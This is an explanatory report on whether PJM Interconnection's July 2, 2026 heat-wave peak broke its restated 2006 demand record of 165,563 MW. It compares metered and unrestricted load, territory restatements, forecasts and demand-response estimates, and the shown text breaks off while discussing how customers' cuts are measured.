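# PJM's July 2026 heat-wave peak and its 2006 demand record of 165,563 MW

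## What is PJM, and what does its 2006 record measure?

PJM Interconnection operates the largest electricity grid in the United States. It serves a region of 67 million people (PJM, 2026) that covers all or parts of 13 states and Washington, D.C., from the New Jersey coast to the Chicago area. Demand is highest on hot summer afternoons, when air conditioners run hardest. PJM usually gives its record as 165,563 megawatts (MW), set on August 2, 2006. (One megawatt serves roughly 800 to 1,000 homes, and 1,000 MW make one gigawatt, GW.) On July 2, 2026, a heat wave brought demand close to that figure while PJM was paying customers to use less. Whether demand broke the record that day depends on how one counts it and on what the 2006 figure includes.

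### What PJM does

PJM coordinates more than 1,400 generating sources and about 88,000 miles of high-voltage line, all owned by other companies, and compares its staff to air traffic controllers (PJM, 2024). It also runs a wholesale market, where plants sell power and utilities buy it, and plans additions to the transmission network. PJM counted 185,989 MW of generating capacity in its territory at the end of 2025.

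The hardest part of the job is matching supply to load at every moment. Load is the electricity that customers are drawing from the grid. The wires store practically no electricity, so if load rises above supply, the plants' spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its standard 60 cycles per second. Small deviations happen all the time, and plants correct them automatically. A large drop can trip protective equipment that disconnects generators to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. Batteries and pumped-water storage help for a few hours if they are already charged.

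As a last resort, PJM can order utilities to cut off some customers, which engineers call load shedding. On August 11, 2025, after equipment failed at a substation near Baltimore, it ordered a very small cut of about 20 MW for 28 minutes. The weak point that day was the transmission network around the city, and local limits like this can keep power from reaching customers even when the region as a whole has plenty.

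A grid has to be big enough for its hour of highest demand, even if some plants and lines then stand idle for most of the year. PJM forecasts the yearly peak up to 20 years ahead and requires a reserve margin on top of it, in case use is unexpectedly high or equipment has problems. For the summer of 2008 the required margin was 15 percent, according to the trade site ElectricNet (2008). *Supply and Demand Statistics for PJM* (2007), a table from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, shows capacity only 14 percent above the record 2006 peak, down from 25 percent above the peak in 2005.

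PJM also uses the forecast peak to decide how much capacity to buy in auctions that pay plants to be available in a later year, and to study which transmission lines the region will need. Its January load forecast (PJM, 2026) highlights the summer of 2028 for an auction and the summer of 2031 for transmission planning. Past peaks affect bills too. PJM's *Network Service Peak Loads 2026* lists the hour of highest demand for the year in each zone (one utility's territory) as a basis for transmission charges. For Dominion in Virginia, that hour was on the morning of January 23, 2025, when demand reached 24,678 MW. PJM also publishes the five hours of highest demand each summer, and many utilities divide capacity costs among large customers by how much each used in those hours, so a factory can lower its bill by predicting them correctly and shutting down during them.

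### Metered and unrestricted load

Suppose the operator of a small grid measures load four times between 5 and 6 p.m. on a hot day and gets 980, 1,000, 1,010 and 990 MW. The instantaneous peak is the highest reading, 1,010 MW. The hourly integrated peak is the average over the hour, 995 MW.

Now suppose the operator had paid a steelworks and some supermarkets to use 30 MW less throughout that hour. Meters record only the power customers use, so the 995 MW is metered load, which reflects the cut. Adding back the 30 MW gives an unrestricted load of 1,025 MW, an estimate of what customers would have used without the request. If the grid's old record was an hourly metered peak of 1,005 MW, the comparable figure is the new hourly metered peak, which is 10 MW lower. The instantaneous reading and the unrestricted load both seem to beat the record, but they measure different things.

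PJM ranks its records by hourly demand. PJM (2010) defined peak demand as the greatest amount of electricity used in a single hour, and New York's grid operator also uses a one-hour average (NYISO, 2006). *June Hot Weather Operations*, a presentation by PJM's senior manager of dispatch, lists two other kinds of peak for July 2, 2026, one instantaneous and one unrestricted (Dajewski, 2026).

PJM's glossary definition of the unrestricted peak is load before any reduction from load management (its term for paid cuts in an emergency) or from lower voltage, which makes many appliances draw a little less power. This is always an estimate because PJM has to work out what each customer would otherwise have used. A PJM spokesperson told Micek (2026), a reporter at S&P Global, that this takes 60 days. PJM's published peaks, including the unrestricted figure, leave out the electricity that rooftop solar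 panels supply on site. If a factory shuts down on its own initiative to lower its bill, both the metered and the unrestricted figures go down.

The choice of measure can change which day was the peak. In August 2010, PJM reported that the highest demand of the year so far was 136,680 MW, on July 6. But the yearly load tables that run up to PJM (2013) put that summer's unrestricted peak on July 7, at 137,788 MW. That figure includes 1,323 MW that PJM added back to the day's metered load of 136,465 MW, which was lower than the July 6 figure.

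Most of what PJM adds back comes from demand response, meaning customers whom PJM pays in advance for committing to cut their use of grid power when it calls on them. PJM is most likely to need them when high load coincides with forced outages, meaning generating capacity that is unavailable because of an unplanned failure or limit. Grid operators across North America share a scale of Energy Emergency Alerts (EEA) for such situations. At EEA 1 an operator has committed all its resources, at EEA 2 it is using emergency measures such as demand response, and at EEA 3 it is cutting customers off or about to. PJM has its own names for many of the steps. In its operations summary for July 2026, PJM (2026) equates its "Maximum Generation Emergency / Load Management" alert with EEA 1.

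### How 144,644 MW became 165,563 MW

PJM reported a peak of 144,644 MW for August 2, 2006, and nobody in its control room saw 165,563 MW that day. FERC's 2007 table lists the 144,644 MW figure, and PJM still gave it as the all-time record in August 2010.

The other 20,919 MW, an addition of about 14 percent, come from territory that joined PJM after 2006. American Transmission Systems, Inc. (ATSI), a network mostly in northern Ohio, joined on June 1, 2011, together with the city utility Cleveland Public Power. Duke Energy's territory in Ohio and Kentucky followed on January 1, 2012, East Kentucky Power Cooperative on June 1, 2013, and the small Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) on December 1, 2018. PJM's original 2006 total did not include demand in these areas, so a 2026 peak would easily exceed it even if no one used more electricity. PJM therefore restates old peaks as if today's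 members had always belonged.

Restating a peak means adding up the load of all areas in the same hour. Adding each area's highest hour instead would overstate the peak, because storms and heat move across a region this wide and the areas do not all peak together. PJM calls the difference "diversity". In its forecast for summer 2012, it subtracted 3,916 MW for diversity between its large regions alone.

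The choice of boundaries can change the totals greatly. The July 2010 peak is 136,465 MW without ATSI and Duke and 154,095 MW with them. For 2004, before the Virginia and most of the Ohio members had joined, FERC lists a summer peak of 77,887 MW. PJM's *2021 Load Report* (2021) uses more recent boundaries and gives 139,279 MW for 2004.

The 2006 peak went through these versions:

| PJM's territory | 2006 peak, metered (MW) | 2006 peak, unrestricted (MW) |
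|---|---|---|
| As of August 2006 | 144,644 | – |
| With ATSI and Cleveland (2011) | 158,258 | – |
| With Duke Ohio/Kentucky (2012) | about 163,750 (derived) | 165,127, later 165,103 |
| With East Kentucky (2013) | 165,492 | 166,866 |
| With OVEC (2018) | 165,563 | 166,929 |

ATSI and Cleveland account for about two thirds of the increase. A fact sheet that PJM issued around 2013 lists 165,492 MW, and the figure was still there after PJM updated the sheet with energy data for 2018. By May 2021, S&P Global (2021) was reporting 165,563 MW, which includes OVEC. The unrestricted column comes from PJM's *Load Report Draft* (2012) and the final reports of 2013, 2016 and 2021. PJM's *2016 Load Report* (2016) adds East Kentucky.

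This also explains why two different figures for the record were in circulation in 2026. In January, the American Public Power Association (2026), which represents city-owned and other public utilities, reported on PJM's new load forecast and gave the record summer peak as 166,929 MW. In May, PJM's summer outlook (2026) gave it as 165,563 MW. Both figures are for the same afternoon. The 2021 load report lists 166,929 MW under "unrestricted peak".

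That 165,563 MW is the metered counterpart is an inference, though I think a safe one can rest on the size of the gap.

The unrestricted 2006 figure of 166,929 MW is 1,366 MW higher than the metered figure of 165,563 MW. PJM put the demand response available in 2006 at 1,677 MW in a later summer outlook. Subtracting 1,366 MW from the unrestricted figures for 2012 and 2013 gives the derived entry in the table. An estimate for 2026 should therefore be compared with the 2006 figure of the same type, unrestricted or metered.

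### July 21, 2011

PJM has announced once before that the 2006 record was broken. On the evening of July 21, 2011, the blog post *PJM Heats Up Record Peak Demand* (Hanger, 2011) reported a peak of 158,704 MW. PJM had said that, after adjustment for its larger territory, anything above 158,448 MW would be a new record. The next day PJM (2011) declared a record of 158,450 MW, against a restated 158,258 MW for 2006. Both figures were slightly lower than the earlier ones.

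The margin was 192 MW, or about a tenth of a percent. ATSI had joined seven weeks earlier, and the 2006 figure in the comparison included an estimate of its customers' demand that year. In the same heat wave, New York's demand fell 74 MW short of its own record, also set on August 2, 2006, according to the EIA, the statistics agency of the US Energy Department.

PJM now ranks July 21, 2011 as its second-highest peak, at 163,853 MW. Most of the increase from the earlier figure of 158,450 MW comes from adding Duke's territory. PJM's January 2012 load report, which includes Duke, lists a metered peak of 163,684 MW and an unrestricted peak of 163,762 MW for that day. The two are almost equal because PJM did not call on demand response.

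The 2011 figure in PJM's ranking, however, seems to leave out East Kentucky. In May 2013, a few weeks before the cooperative joined, PJM (2013) gave its all-time peak as 163,848 MW, within 5 MW of the figure it now ranks for 2011. By contrast, the 2011 peak in PJM's unrestricted tables, which do include the later members, rose by about 1,800 MW, from 163,721 MW in the 2013 report to 165,524 MW in the 2021 report. If this reading is right, PJM raised the 2006 peak to include East Kentucky and OVEC but left the 2011 peak as it was.

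Adding the missing 1,800 MW would bring the ranked figure for 2011 to about 165,650 MW, some 90 MW above the 2006 record. Subtracting the 78 MW by which unrestricted load exceeded metered load on the 2011 peak day from the figure in the 2021 report instead gives about 165,450 MW, some 120 MW below the record. The two days are practically tied in metered load, and their order depends on which readings one trusts. The 163,760 MW that PJM (2012) gave in May 2012 as its all-time peak could refer to either day, since it is 2 MW from the unrestricted peak of 2011 and 1 MW from the metered peak of 2006 as derived from the 2012 draft.

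In unrestricted load, the 2006 peak is 1,405 MW higher than the 2011 peak, because customers had cut their use in 2006 and had hardly done so in 2011. The case for August 2, 2006 as the day of highest demand before 2026 is therefore stronger on this measure than on the one PJM normally uses for its ranking.

### The ranking before 2026

These are the six highest summer peaks in PJM's ranking as of February 2026, with the unrestricted figures from its load reports and yearly peak lists alongside:

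| Date | PJM's ranking (MW) | Unrestricted (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2006 | 165,563 | 166,929 |
| July 21, 2011 | 163,853 | 165,524 |
| June 23, 2025 | 161,297 (preliminary) | 160,649 |
| July 22, 2011 | 161,166 | – |
| June 24, 2025 | 160,941 (preliminary) | 160,629 |
| July 18, 2013 | 159,700 | 159,149 |

The ranking below the top two places is less certain. Unrestricted load cannot be lower than metered load for the same hour, but the values for both days in June 2025 show it several hundred megawatts lower. PJM's *Summer 2025 Weather Normalized RTO Coincident Peaks*, compiled after the summer, gives the unrestricted values, so the preliminary metered figures were most likely somewhat too high or covered slightly different load. PJM warns against basing decisions on the preliminary figures. The figure for July 22, 2011 probably also excludes East Kentucky, and including it would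 move that day up to third. No day from 2007 is among PJM's six, although that year's unrestricted peak, 162,035 MW on August 8, was higher than 2025's.

### Why the record stood for twenty years

Extreme weather is one reason. PJM calculates what each summer's peak would have been in normal weather. For 2006, this weather-normalized figure is 154,054 MW, almost 13,000 MW below the unrestricted peak. The 2011 peak exceeded its weather-normalized figure by about as much, but such heat is rare. From 2014 to 2024, no unrestricted summer peak came within 14,000 MW of the 2006 peak. The highest was 152,307 MW in 2024, according to PJM's *Summer 2024 RTO Coincident Peaks (5CP)* (2024).

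Heat alone would not have kept the 2006 record standing if demand had grown as PJM expected. In January 2007, PJM forecast that peak demand would rise by 16.7 percent in ten years (ElectricNet, 2007). The weather-normalized peak instead fell by almost 3 percent between 2007 and 2017. PJM was slow to lower its forecasts. In January 2012 it still expected a normal peak of 176,420 MW for the summer of 2022. The weather-normalized peak that summer was 148,894 MW, even though PJM's territory had grown slightly (PJM, *Summer 2022 Weather Normalized RTO Coincident Peaks*, 2023).

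The recession explains part of the shortfall. Annual energy use fell by 5 percent in 2009, and in 2019 it was still about 6 percent below its 2007 level. Efficiency probably explains more of the long stagnation. In its 2021 load report, PJM splits the normalized summer peak into a cooling part and a base that does not depend on the weather. From 2006 to 2019, the cooling part rose by about 500 MW while the base fell by about 5,700 MW. So the net decline came from uses other than air conditioning, such as lighting, refrigerators and machinery.

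The evidence for homes is more direct. PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026) describes a demand model that tracks how many households own each appliance and how efficient it is. In 1998, miscellaneous devices such as game consoles and coffee makers made up about a fifth of household use that does not depend on the weather. They now make up about half. PJM attributes this as much to falling use by other appliances as to growth in miscellaneous devices, so more efficient refrigerators and lamps offset the load that new devices added.

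Rooftop solar lowers the load on the grid without lowering consumption. Its output is strong in the early afternoon and fades towards evening, which tends to push the peak later. The 2006 peak fell between 4 and 5 p.m. In PJM's list of peak hours, every summer peak from 2021 to 2024 fell between 5 and 6 p.m. It is harder to say how many megawatts the panels took off each of those peaks, but the reduction must have been small in the years just after 2006.

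By 2025 the long decline had ended. That summer's weather-normalized peak was 153,870 MW, almost exactly the 2006 level, so a heat wave as severe as the one in 2006 could again produce a peak of record size. In January 2026 PJM expected the summer peak to grow by 3.6 percent a year over the following decade, up from the 0.3 percent it had expected in 2021.

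## What did PJM forecast for July 2, and how unusual was the heat?

PJM's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026), published eight weeks before the heat wave, put the summer's expected peak at about 156,400 MW and the capacity to serve it at about 180,200 MW. PJM also planned for "unlikely but plausible" load of up to 169,100 MW. In a presentation to Pennsylvania's utility commission the same month, PJM (2026) gave three cases for the summer and set them beside those of the year before:

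| Case | Summer 2025 (GW) | Summer 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected peak | 154.0 | 156.4 |
| Study average | 161.0 | 163.3 |
| Study high (90/10 forecast) | 166.6 | 169.1 |
| Installed capacity | 179.2 | 180.2 |

The middle case adds up the zones' separate peaks without deducting 6.9 GW for their peaking at different times, rather than assuming a hotter summer. This makes it useful for testing the transmission lines.

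By PJM's own calculation, its 180.2 GW of capacity was too small for the 90/10 forecast, though it looks ample for the expected peak. After subtracting 12.8 GW for plants out of service and 1.5 GW for firm export commitments, PJM had 165.9 GW to meet a load of 169.1 GW. It also wanted to keep 3.5 GW in reserve. To do both, it would have to stop other exports and call on about 6.7 GW of the 7.8 GW of demand response it had under contract, so its plan for a very hot day included heavy use of demand response from the start.

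PJM also studied worse combinations. Low wind and solar output would remove another 3.9 GW, and the largest gas-related failure in its study would remove 4.7 GW. If both happened on a 90/10 day, PJM would be 7.5 GW short even after using all its demand response, and would need emergency output from its own plants and whatever power its neighbors could sell.

### What "one in ten" means

*Summer Reliability Assessment* (Fryfogle, 2026) explains that load has a 50 percent chance of exceeding PJM's 50/50 forecast and a 10 percent chance of exceeding its 90/10 forecast. These chances apply separately to each summer, so over ten summers the probability that load exceeds that year's 90/10 forecast at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

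The spread between the two comes from the weather. PJM's forecasting model calculates hourly load in each zone from its appliance data, the state of the economy and readings at nearby weather stations. PJM uses only O'Hare airport for the Chicago zone but blends five stations for American Electric Power's territory, which stretches from Indiana to Virginia. Because nobody can know the summer's weather in spring, PJM runs the model with the weather of many past years.

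When PJM studies how much capacity it needs, it takes 31 historical weather years and shifts each one by up to six days forward or backward, according to Graf's *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM*. The shifts let a heat wave that fell on a weekend also land on working days. They produce 13 versions of each year, or 403 simulated years in all. In a set of that size, about 200 yearly peaks lie above the 50/50 level and about 40 above the 90/10 level.

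These forecasts are for unrestricted load. Power Magazine reports that PJM adds the effect of load management back to metered load before fitting the model. The comparable figure for July 2 is therefore PJM's preliminary estimate of 168,158 MW. That is almost 11,800 MW above the expected peak and within 1 GW of the 90/10 forecast, as Hanson (2026) notes in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*. If the simulated peaks roughly follow a bell curve, PJM's spring forecast implied about a 12 percent chance of load that high, or one summer in eight.

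Load had also exceeded the expected peak in 2025. Two such summers in a row are only weak evidence that the forecasts are too low, because load would exceed accurate 50/50 forecasts two years running a quarter of the time.

### Was NERC more worried than PJM?

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, publishes its own assessment each summer. WDAD Radio (2026), a Pennsylvania station, called it "more cautious" than PJM's outlook. As evidence, the station cited a separate alert about data centers, in which NERC warned that large computing loads can behave differently from traditional customers and questioned whether utilities were ready for them. NERC did not predict in that alert that PJM would run short of power.

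NERC's outlook for PJM's supply was little more pessimistic than PJM's own. A NERC analyst called the assessment "a positive story", according to Utility Dive, and the areas it flagged for elevated risk in extreme conditions were parts of New England, the Northwest, Saskatchewan and West Texas. FERC's *Summer Assessment* (2026) reports NERC's finding that every region would have adequate resources under normal conditions. The American Public Power Association reported that NERC also listed general hazards, including growth in large loads, low wind, and early heat while plants are still down for maintenance.

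Fryfogle of ReliabilityFirst, the regional body under NERC that covers most of PJM, rated PJM's risk as normal, with a forecast reserve margin of 26.2 percent against a required 18.6 percent. At the 50/50 forecast, PJM could cope with about 27,600 MW of unavailable generation, and the chance of losing that much was about 5 percent. At the 90/10 forecast, the limit fell to 15,000 MW and the chance of losing that much rose to just under 50 percent, a risk the reserve margin alone does not show. Fryfogle still called this normal risk, but expected PJM to be more likely to need demand response.

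### The forecast climbs past the record

PJM began preparing on June 25, when it asked plant owners to end maintenance work by June 29. At 5 a.m. the next day, it forecast a peak of 160,892 MW for Thursday, July 2, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). That would have been slightly below the highest load of 2025.

By June 27 the forecast had risen to about 162,860 MW, according to a letter to the US Energy Department from Michael Bryson, PJM's senior vice president of operations. Bryson (2026), in *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, wrote of "a potential new all-time PJM peak load", although the forecast was 2,700 MW below the record. He added that the forecast could still rise with the temperatures. In a second request on June 29, Bryson repeated the same figure but described July 2 as a projected all-time high.

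The second letter probably used current wording but outdated figures. That same afternoon, *Amid high heat, power demand in PJM territory could set records* (Condon, 2026) reported that PJM was projecting more than 166,000 MW.

The forecast barely changed after that. When bidding closed in the day-ahead market, where traders buy and sell power for the following day, the forecast for 5 to 6 p.m. was 166,074 MW, according to *Queue the Fireworks* (Torres, 2026), a post on a data vendor's blog. On the morning of July 2, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that PJM expected to break the 2006 record. S&P Global's *Extreme US heat wave boosts power prices, demand as temps reach 100 F* (2026) gives that day's forecast as 166,241 MW, about 680 MW above the record and 5,300 MW above the June 26 forecast.

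PJM's forecast of 166,241 MW was about 1,900 MW, or 1.1 percent, below its estimate of unrestricted load. FactSet's *Heat Wave Drives Near-Record Load in PJM* (2026) puts peak metered load at 162,648 MW, and the forecast was 2.2 percent above that. The unrestricted comparison is fairer if, as seems likely, the forecast did not allow for the cuts that PJM ordered later. An error of 1.1 percent is ordinary, since PJM assumes forecast errors with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percent in the capacity study that Graf describes.

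### The heat of July 2

A heat dome, a slow-moving area of high pressure that traps hot air beneath it, built over the western part of PJM's territory on June 29 and 30 and then spread east. PJM averages the region's weather, giving more weight to places with more load. On July 2 the average high was 97°F, which Dajewski marks as an all-time record.

PJM's temperature-humidity index, a measure of heat stress, reached 85, also a record. On an average summer day from 2015 to 2025, it peaked at 76. The index runs lower than the heat index used in weather reports, which averaged 105°F across the region at its worst that week and reached 114°F in Richmond.

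Philadelphia reached 102°F on July 2 by PJM's figures (101°F by Hanson's), and Baltimore reached 102°F. The extent of the heat across PJM's territory was more unusual than these highs. Chicago reached 94°F the same day, Columbus 95°F and Washington 101°F. On July 16, 2024, Washington was hotter, at 103°F, but Chicago reached only 85°F, the regional average was 93°F, and load peaked at 152.6 GW.

Humidity raises load because air conditioners have to condense water out of the air as well as cool it, so they run longer to hold the same indoor temperature. In May, PJM told Pennsylvania's regulators to expect more air conditioning for this reason, including outside peak hours. On July 17, 2012, the average high was 96°F, only one degree lower than on July 2, 2026, but the temperature-humidity index was 83.

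Moist air also keeps the nights warm. Climate Impact Company's *Incoming Heat Surge for High Demand PJM Sector* (2025), a private forecast for the June 2025 heat wave, describes lows near 80°F and load that rises with each successive hot day. Walls and roofs that have not cooled by morning keep giving off heat indoors, and air conditioners must remove it along with the new day's heat. In the 2026 heat wave, the warmest overnight low was 83°F in Philadelphia and 80°F in Chicago. July 2 was Chicago's fourth day in a row above 90°F.

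The heat is difficult to compare directly with that of August 2, 2006, because Dajewski's table of earlier hot days begins in 2012, but load allows an indirect comparison. The unrestricted peak of 2006 was 8.4 percent above that year's weather-normalized peak. The estimate for July 2, 2026 was 7.5 percent above the 50/50 forecast, which is roughly the same kind of baseline. This suggests that the weather raised load by about the same proportion in both years, even if July 2 was the hotter day.

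### The holiday weekend and "possible saturation"

The table compares PJM's forecasts with the temperatures and peaks that Dajewski reported to PJM's operating committee a week later. The table's July 2 peak must include the reductions PJM ordered, although it is slightly higher than the 168,158 MW given elsewhere in the same presentation.

| Day | Average high (°F) | Temperature-humidity index | Forecast of June 26 (MW) | Later forecast (MW) | Peak (GW) |
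|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 29 | 88 | 80 | 141,807 | – | 144.2 |
| June 30 | 90 | 81 | 150,188 | – | 149.7 |
| July 1 | 95 | 84 | 157,827 | 159,563 (June 27) | 161.6 |
| July 2 | 97 | 85 | 160,892 | 166,241 (July 2) | 168.3 |
| July 3 | 95 | 84 | – | – | 159.4 |

The June 26 forecast was nearly exact for June 30, about 2 percent too low for July 1 and more than 4 percent too low for July 2. On July 2, *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order 202-26-32* (Bryson, 2026) projected 148,725 MW for Saturday, July 4, and 140,153 MW for Sunday. Dajewski reports that loads from July 3 to 5 instead came in below forecast, and blames errors in the temperature forecast and the effect of the holiday. The scale on the chart of the week's peak errors ends at 5 percent, so none of the errors was very large. By comparison, PJM's *System Operations Report* (2026) lists errors of up to 7.47 percent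 on days when cooler weather or thunderstorms kept load down.

Both of Dajewski's explanations are plausible. The National Weather Service had expected 104°F in Philadelphia on July 3, but the city reached only 102°F. Chicago cooled to 86°F, and clusters of severe thunderstorms crossed the region over the weekend. Independence Day fell on a Saturday, so many workplaces closed on Friday, July 3. The average high and the index were the same that Friday as on Wednesday, July 1, but load was 2.2 GW lower, assuming the Friday figure also includes the reductions PJM ordered. The holiday's effect may have been larger than that, since two more days of heat should have pushed load up.

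Dajewski also lists "possible saturation" among the challenges for PJM's forecasters, without giving figures. An air conditioner normally switches on and off to hold a set temperature. On a hot enough day it runs continuously, and more heat can then add little to the power it uses. If enough air conditioners reach that point, load rises less with each added degree, and a model trained on milder days will forecast too much load.

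The weekday peaks show no sign of this flattening. From June 30 to July 1 the average high rose by five degrees and load by 11.9 GW, or 2.4 GW per degree. From July 1 to July 2 it rose by two degrees and load by 6.7 GW, or more than 3 GW per degree. The second rate is very uncertain because the temperatures are rounded to whole degrees, and heat stored in buildings could have hidden some flattening.

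The spring forecast gives more reason to suspect saturation. Record heat on an ordinary Thursday should have produced a load near the top of PJM's simulated years, but unrestricted load stayed just below a level that load exceeds in one year out of ten. Voluntary savings also lower unrestricted load, so they could explain this too. Condon reported that Baltimore Gas & Electric and Potomac Edison were asking customers to turn up their thermostats and put off using ovens and dryers until late evening.

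## How much demand materialized, and did the record fall?

PJM ranks its peaks by metered load, and by that measure the 2006 record did not fall. Metered load averaged about 162,200 MW in the highest hour of July 2, 2026, about 3,400 MW, or 2 percent, below the 165,563 MW of August 2006. PJM's preliminary estimate of unrestricted load was 168,158 MW, which would break the record if it is right. To get that estimate, PJM took the metered load and added about 6,000 MW that it had asked customers to stop using, before it had the meter data to show how much they actually cut.

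### The readings for July 1 to 3

PJM's own hourly metered figure for July 2 is hard to find. Neither Dajewski's presentation nor Baker's *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (2026), presented to another PJM committee in August, lists it. The figure of 162.2 GW comes from *PJM's Summer Search* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Energy GPS. PJM's unrestricted estimate minus the 6,113 MW of demand response it reported for the day is 162,045 MW, close to Energy GPS's figure.

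| Day | Load (MW) | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 | about 161,600 | Metered; PJM ordered no cuts, so unrestricted load was the same | Dajewski |
| July 2, 5:55 p.m. | 162,713 | Metered, instantaneous | Dajewski |
| July 2 | 162,648 | Metered, interval unclear | FactSet |
| July 2 | about 162,200 | Metered, hourly | Energy GPS |
| July 2, 5 to 6 p.m. | 168,158 | Unrestricted, preliminary | Dajewski; hour from Micek |
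| July 3 | about 159,400 | Probably unrestricted | Dajewski |
| July 3 | about 154,400 | Metered, derived | 159,400 minus 5,037 of demand response |

FactSet's number is probably not an hourly average. It is only 65 MW below the highest single reading of the day, and load rarely stays that flat for an hour. FactSet's peak for June 30 is also a few hundred megawatts above the one in Dajewski's table of daily peaks. Readings taken every few minutes would explain both differences.

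Dajewski's table seems to mix two kinds of load without labeling them. Its highest entries for 2024 and 2025, 152.6 and 160.2 GW, match the metered peaks that Energy GPS lists for those years, but its 168.3 GW for July 2 includes demand response. Metered load rose by only 2 GW, or 1.3 percent, in a year, while the table's entries make the increase look like 8 GW.

July 3 was as hot and humid as July 1, and PJM again called on all its demand response. It is less certain, however, whether the 159.4 GW figure for July 3 already includes the 5,037 MW of demand response that PJM reported for that day. If it does, metered load was about 154.4 GW. If it does not, unrestricted load was about 164.4 GW, almost 3 GW above July 1, which seems unlikely for the Friday of a holiday weekend when loads were running below forecast.

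July 1 is the easiest of the three days to interpret. Its peak of 161.6 GW would place fourth in PJM's ranking of peaks, just ahead of June 23, 2025. In *PJM Coincident Peak Alert Program*, a market update from the energy adviser Freedom Energy Logistics, Plante (2026) found that July 1 and July 2 both exceeded every peak of the previous ten years on the metered data then available. Daily peaks from July 1 to 7, including the cooler weekend, averaged 145,754 MW, which Micek put at 22 percent above the June average and 9 percent above the same period of 2025.

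### How PJM arrived at 168,158 MW

Aggregators, which PJM calls curtailment service providers, sign up customers for demand response and report how much those customers could cut. The 6,113 MW in Dajewski's chart "Load Management Availability" is the total of these reports. It is the average reduction the aggregators expected between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m., when their customers have to be available.

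The chart shows how much aggregators expected to be able to deliver each day from June 29 to July 5, including the five days on which PJM ordered no cuts. On Saturday, July 4, they expected to be able to deliver 5,470 MW, though PJM ordered no cuts that day. In its July 10 statement, however, PJM called the same 6,113 MW its estimate of "preliminary demand response performance", and Hanson also used the phrase. It was reasonable for PJM to use the number as a stand-in because it had no meter data yet, but "performance" makes it sound like a result.

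The demand reduction aggregators can offer depends on what their customers are doing that day. On July 2, they could offer 78 percent of the roughly 7,800 MW PJM had under contract. That amount fell by more than 1,000 MW on Friday and reached its low for the week, 4,348 MW, on Sunday, probably because factories closed for the holiday had little left to switch off.

PJM spokesperson Dan Lockwood told Micek that the estimate "adds in demand response to the measured load", but did not give either figure. If PJM added the full 6,113 MW of demand response, its hourly metered load was 162,045 MW. PJM would have added about 5,960 MW if the metered load was 162,200 MW. The unexplained 168.3 GW in Dajewski's table equals 162.2 GW plus 6.1 GW, so PJM may have calculated the total twice with slightly different meter data.

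Adding the whole amount of demand response is hard to justify for the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. PJM did not call on emergency demand response until 5 p.m., according to its *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026), a summary from July 8. Customers with half an hour's notice had until 5:30 to act, those with an hour had until 6:00, and those with two hours had until 7:00. In the western zones, even the quickest pre-emergency customers had until 5:15. A 100 MW cut lowers the hourly average by 75 MW if it starts at 5:15, by 50 MW if it starts at 5:30, and not at all if it starts at 6:00.

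The delay was shorter around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's territory, because at 5:36 p.m. PJM ordered every demand response customer there to cut load at once. Some customers elsewhere may have acted before their deadline. The twelve-hour average could also be too low for late afternoon, when there is the most air-conditioning load to shed. These effects offset some of the overcount, but how much is hard to say without knowing the size of the emergency class.

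Correcting the timing might not lower the final peak by the same amount. More customers had cut their use by the following hour, so unrestricted load may have peaked between 6 and 7 p.m. instead.

### How large did the cuts have to be?

The uncertainty matters less if the estimate is well above the cuts needed for a record. Those cuts equal the old record minus the metered load of July 2. The result depends mainly on whether the 2006 peak to beat is the metered 165,563 MW or the unrestricted 166,929 MW, and less on which metered figure is used for 2026. The percentages are shares of the 6,113 MW.

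| Metered load on July 2 (MW) | Cuts needed to pass 165,563 MW | Cuts needed to pass 166,929 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 162,045 (PJM's estimate minus 6,113) | 3,518 (58%) | 4,884 (80%) |
| 162,200 (Energy GPS) | 3,363 (55%) | 4,729 (77%) |
| 162,648 (FactSet) | 2,915 (48%) | 4,281 (70%) |

For unrestricted load to exceed 165,563 MW, customers therefore had to deliver a little over half of the cuts the aggregators expected. To exceed 166,929 MW, the 2006 peak measured on the same basis, they had to deliver more than three quarters. PJM's estimate is only 1,229 MW above that peak. If more than 1,229 MW of the cuts came too late for the peak hour, the estimate for that hour falls below the 2006 peak even if every customer did exactly as promised.

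PJM's forecast offers a rough check that does not rely on the aggregators. When the day-ahead market closed, before PJM had asked anyone to cut use, it expected a load of 166,074 MW for the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. Metered load was about 3,900 MW lower. If the forecast was exactly right, the cuts equaled that gap, and demand without them would have exceeded 165,563 MW but not 166,929 MW. But PJM's forecasts at this level of load are usually off by about 2,000 MW in either direction, so this check cannot rule out the full 6,113 MW of cuts.

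Temperatures give a similar estimate of the cuts. If demand had risen by 2.4 GW per degree, as it did the day before, the two-degree increase on July 2 would have brought the peak to about 166.4 GW, which implies cuts of 4.2 GW. This check is cruder than the forecast because the temperatures are rounded and buildings store heat.

Both checks make it fairly likely that unrestricted load exceeded 165,563 MW. The odds that it also exceeded 166,929 MW look closer to even than PJM's wording implies. The aggregators' reports are still evidence, and the aggregators had a contractual duty to deliver. But Baker notes that neither day included a performance assessment interval, when PJM imposes its heaviest penalties on capacity suppliers that fall short, so the aggregators risked smaller penalties than they would in a worse emergency.

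### Sixty days, and then October

Lockwood told Micek on July 10 that PJM was "estimating that it's a new peak" but had not confirmed it.

The 60 days PJM needs to measure the July 2 cuts ended on August 31, when Baker says the meter data for settling payments were due. Baker gives September 1 as the due date for the July 3 cuts. The data PJM uses to check whether customers met their commitments were due on September 14.

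These data can change the estimate a good deal, because meters don't measure what a customer would otherwise have used. Suppose a plant was drawing 4 MW at 5:30 p.m. on July 2. It cut 6 MW if it would otherwise have drawn 10 MW, but only 3 MW if it had already sent one shift home for the holiday and would have drawn 7 MW. The calculated cut depends on the ordinary level of use that PJM compares with the meter reading.

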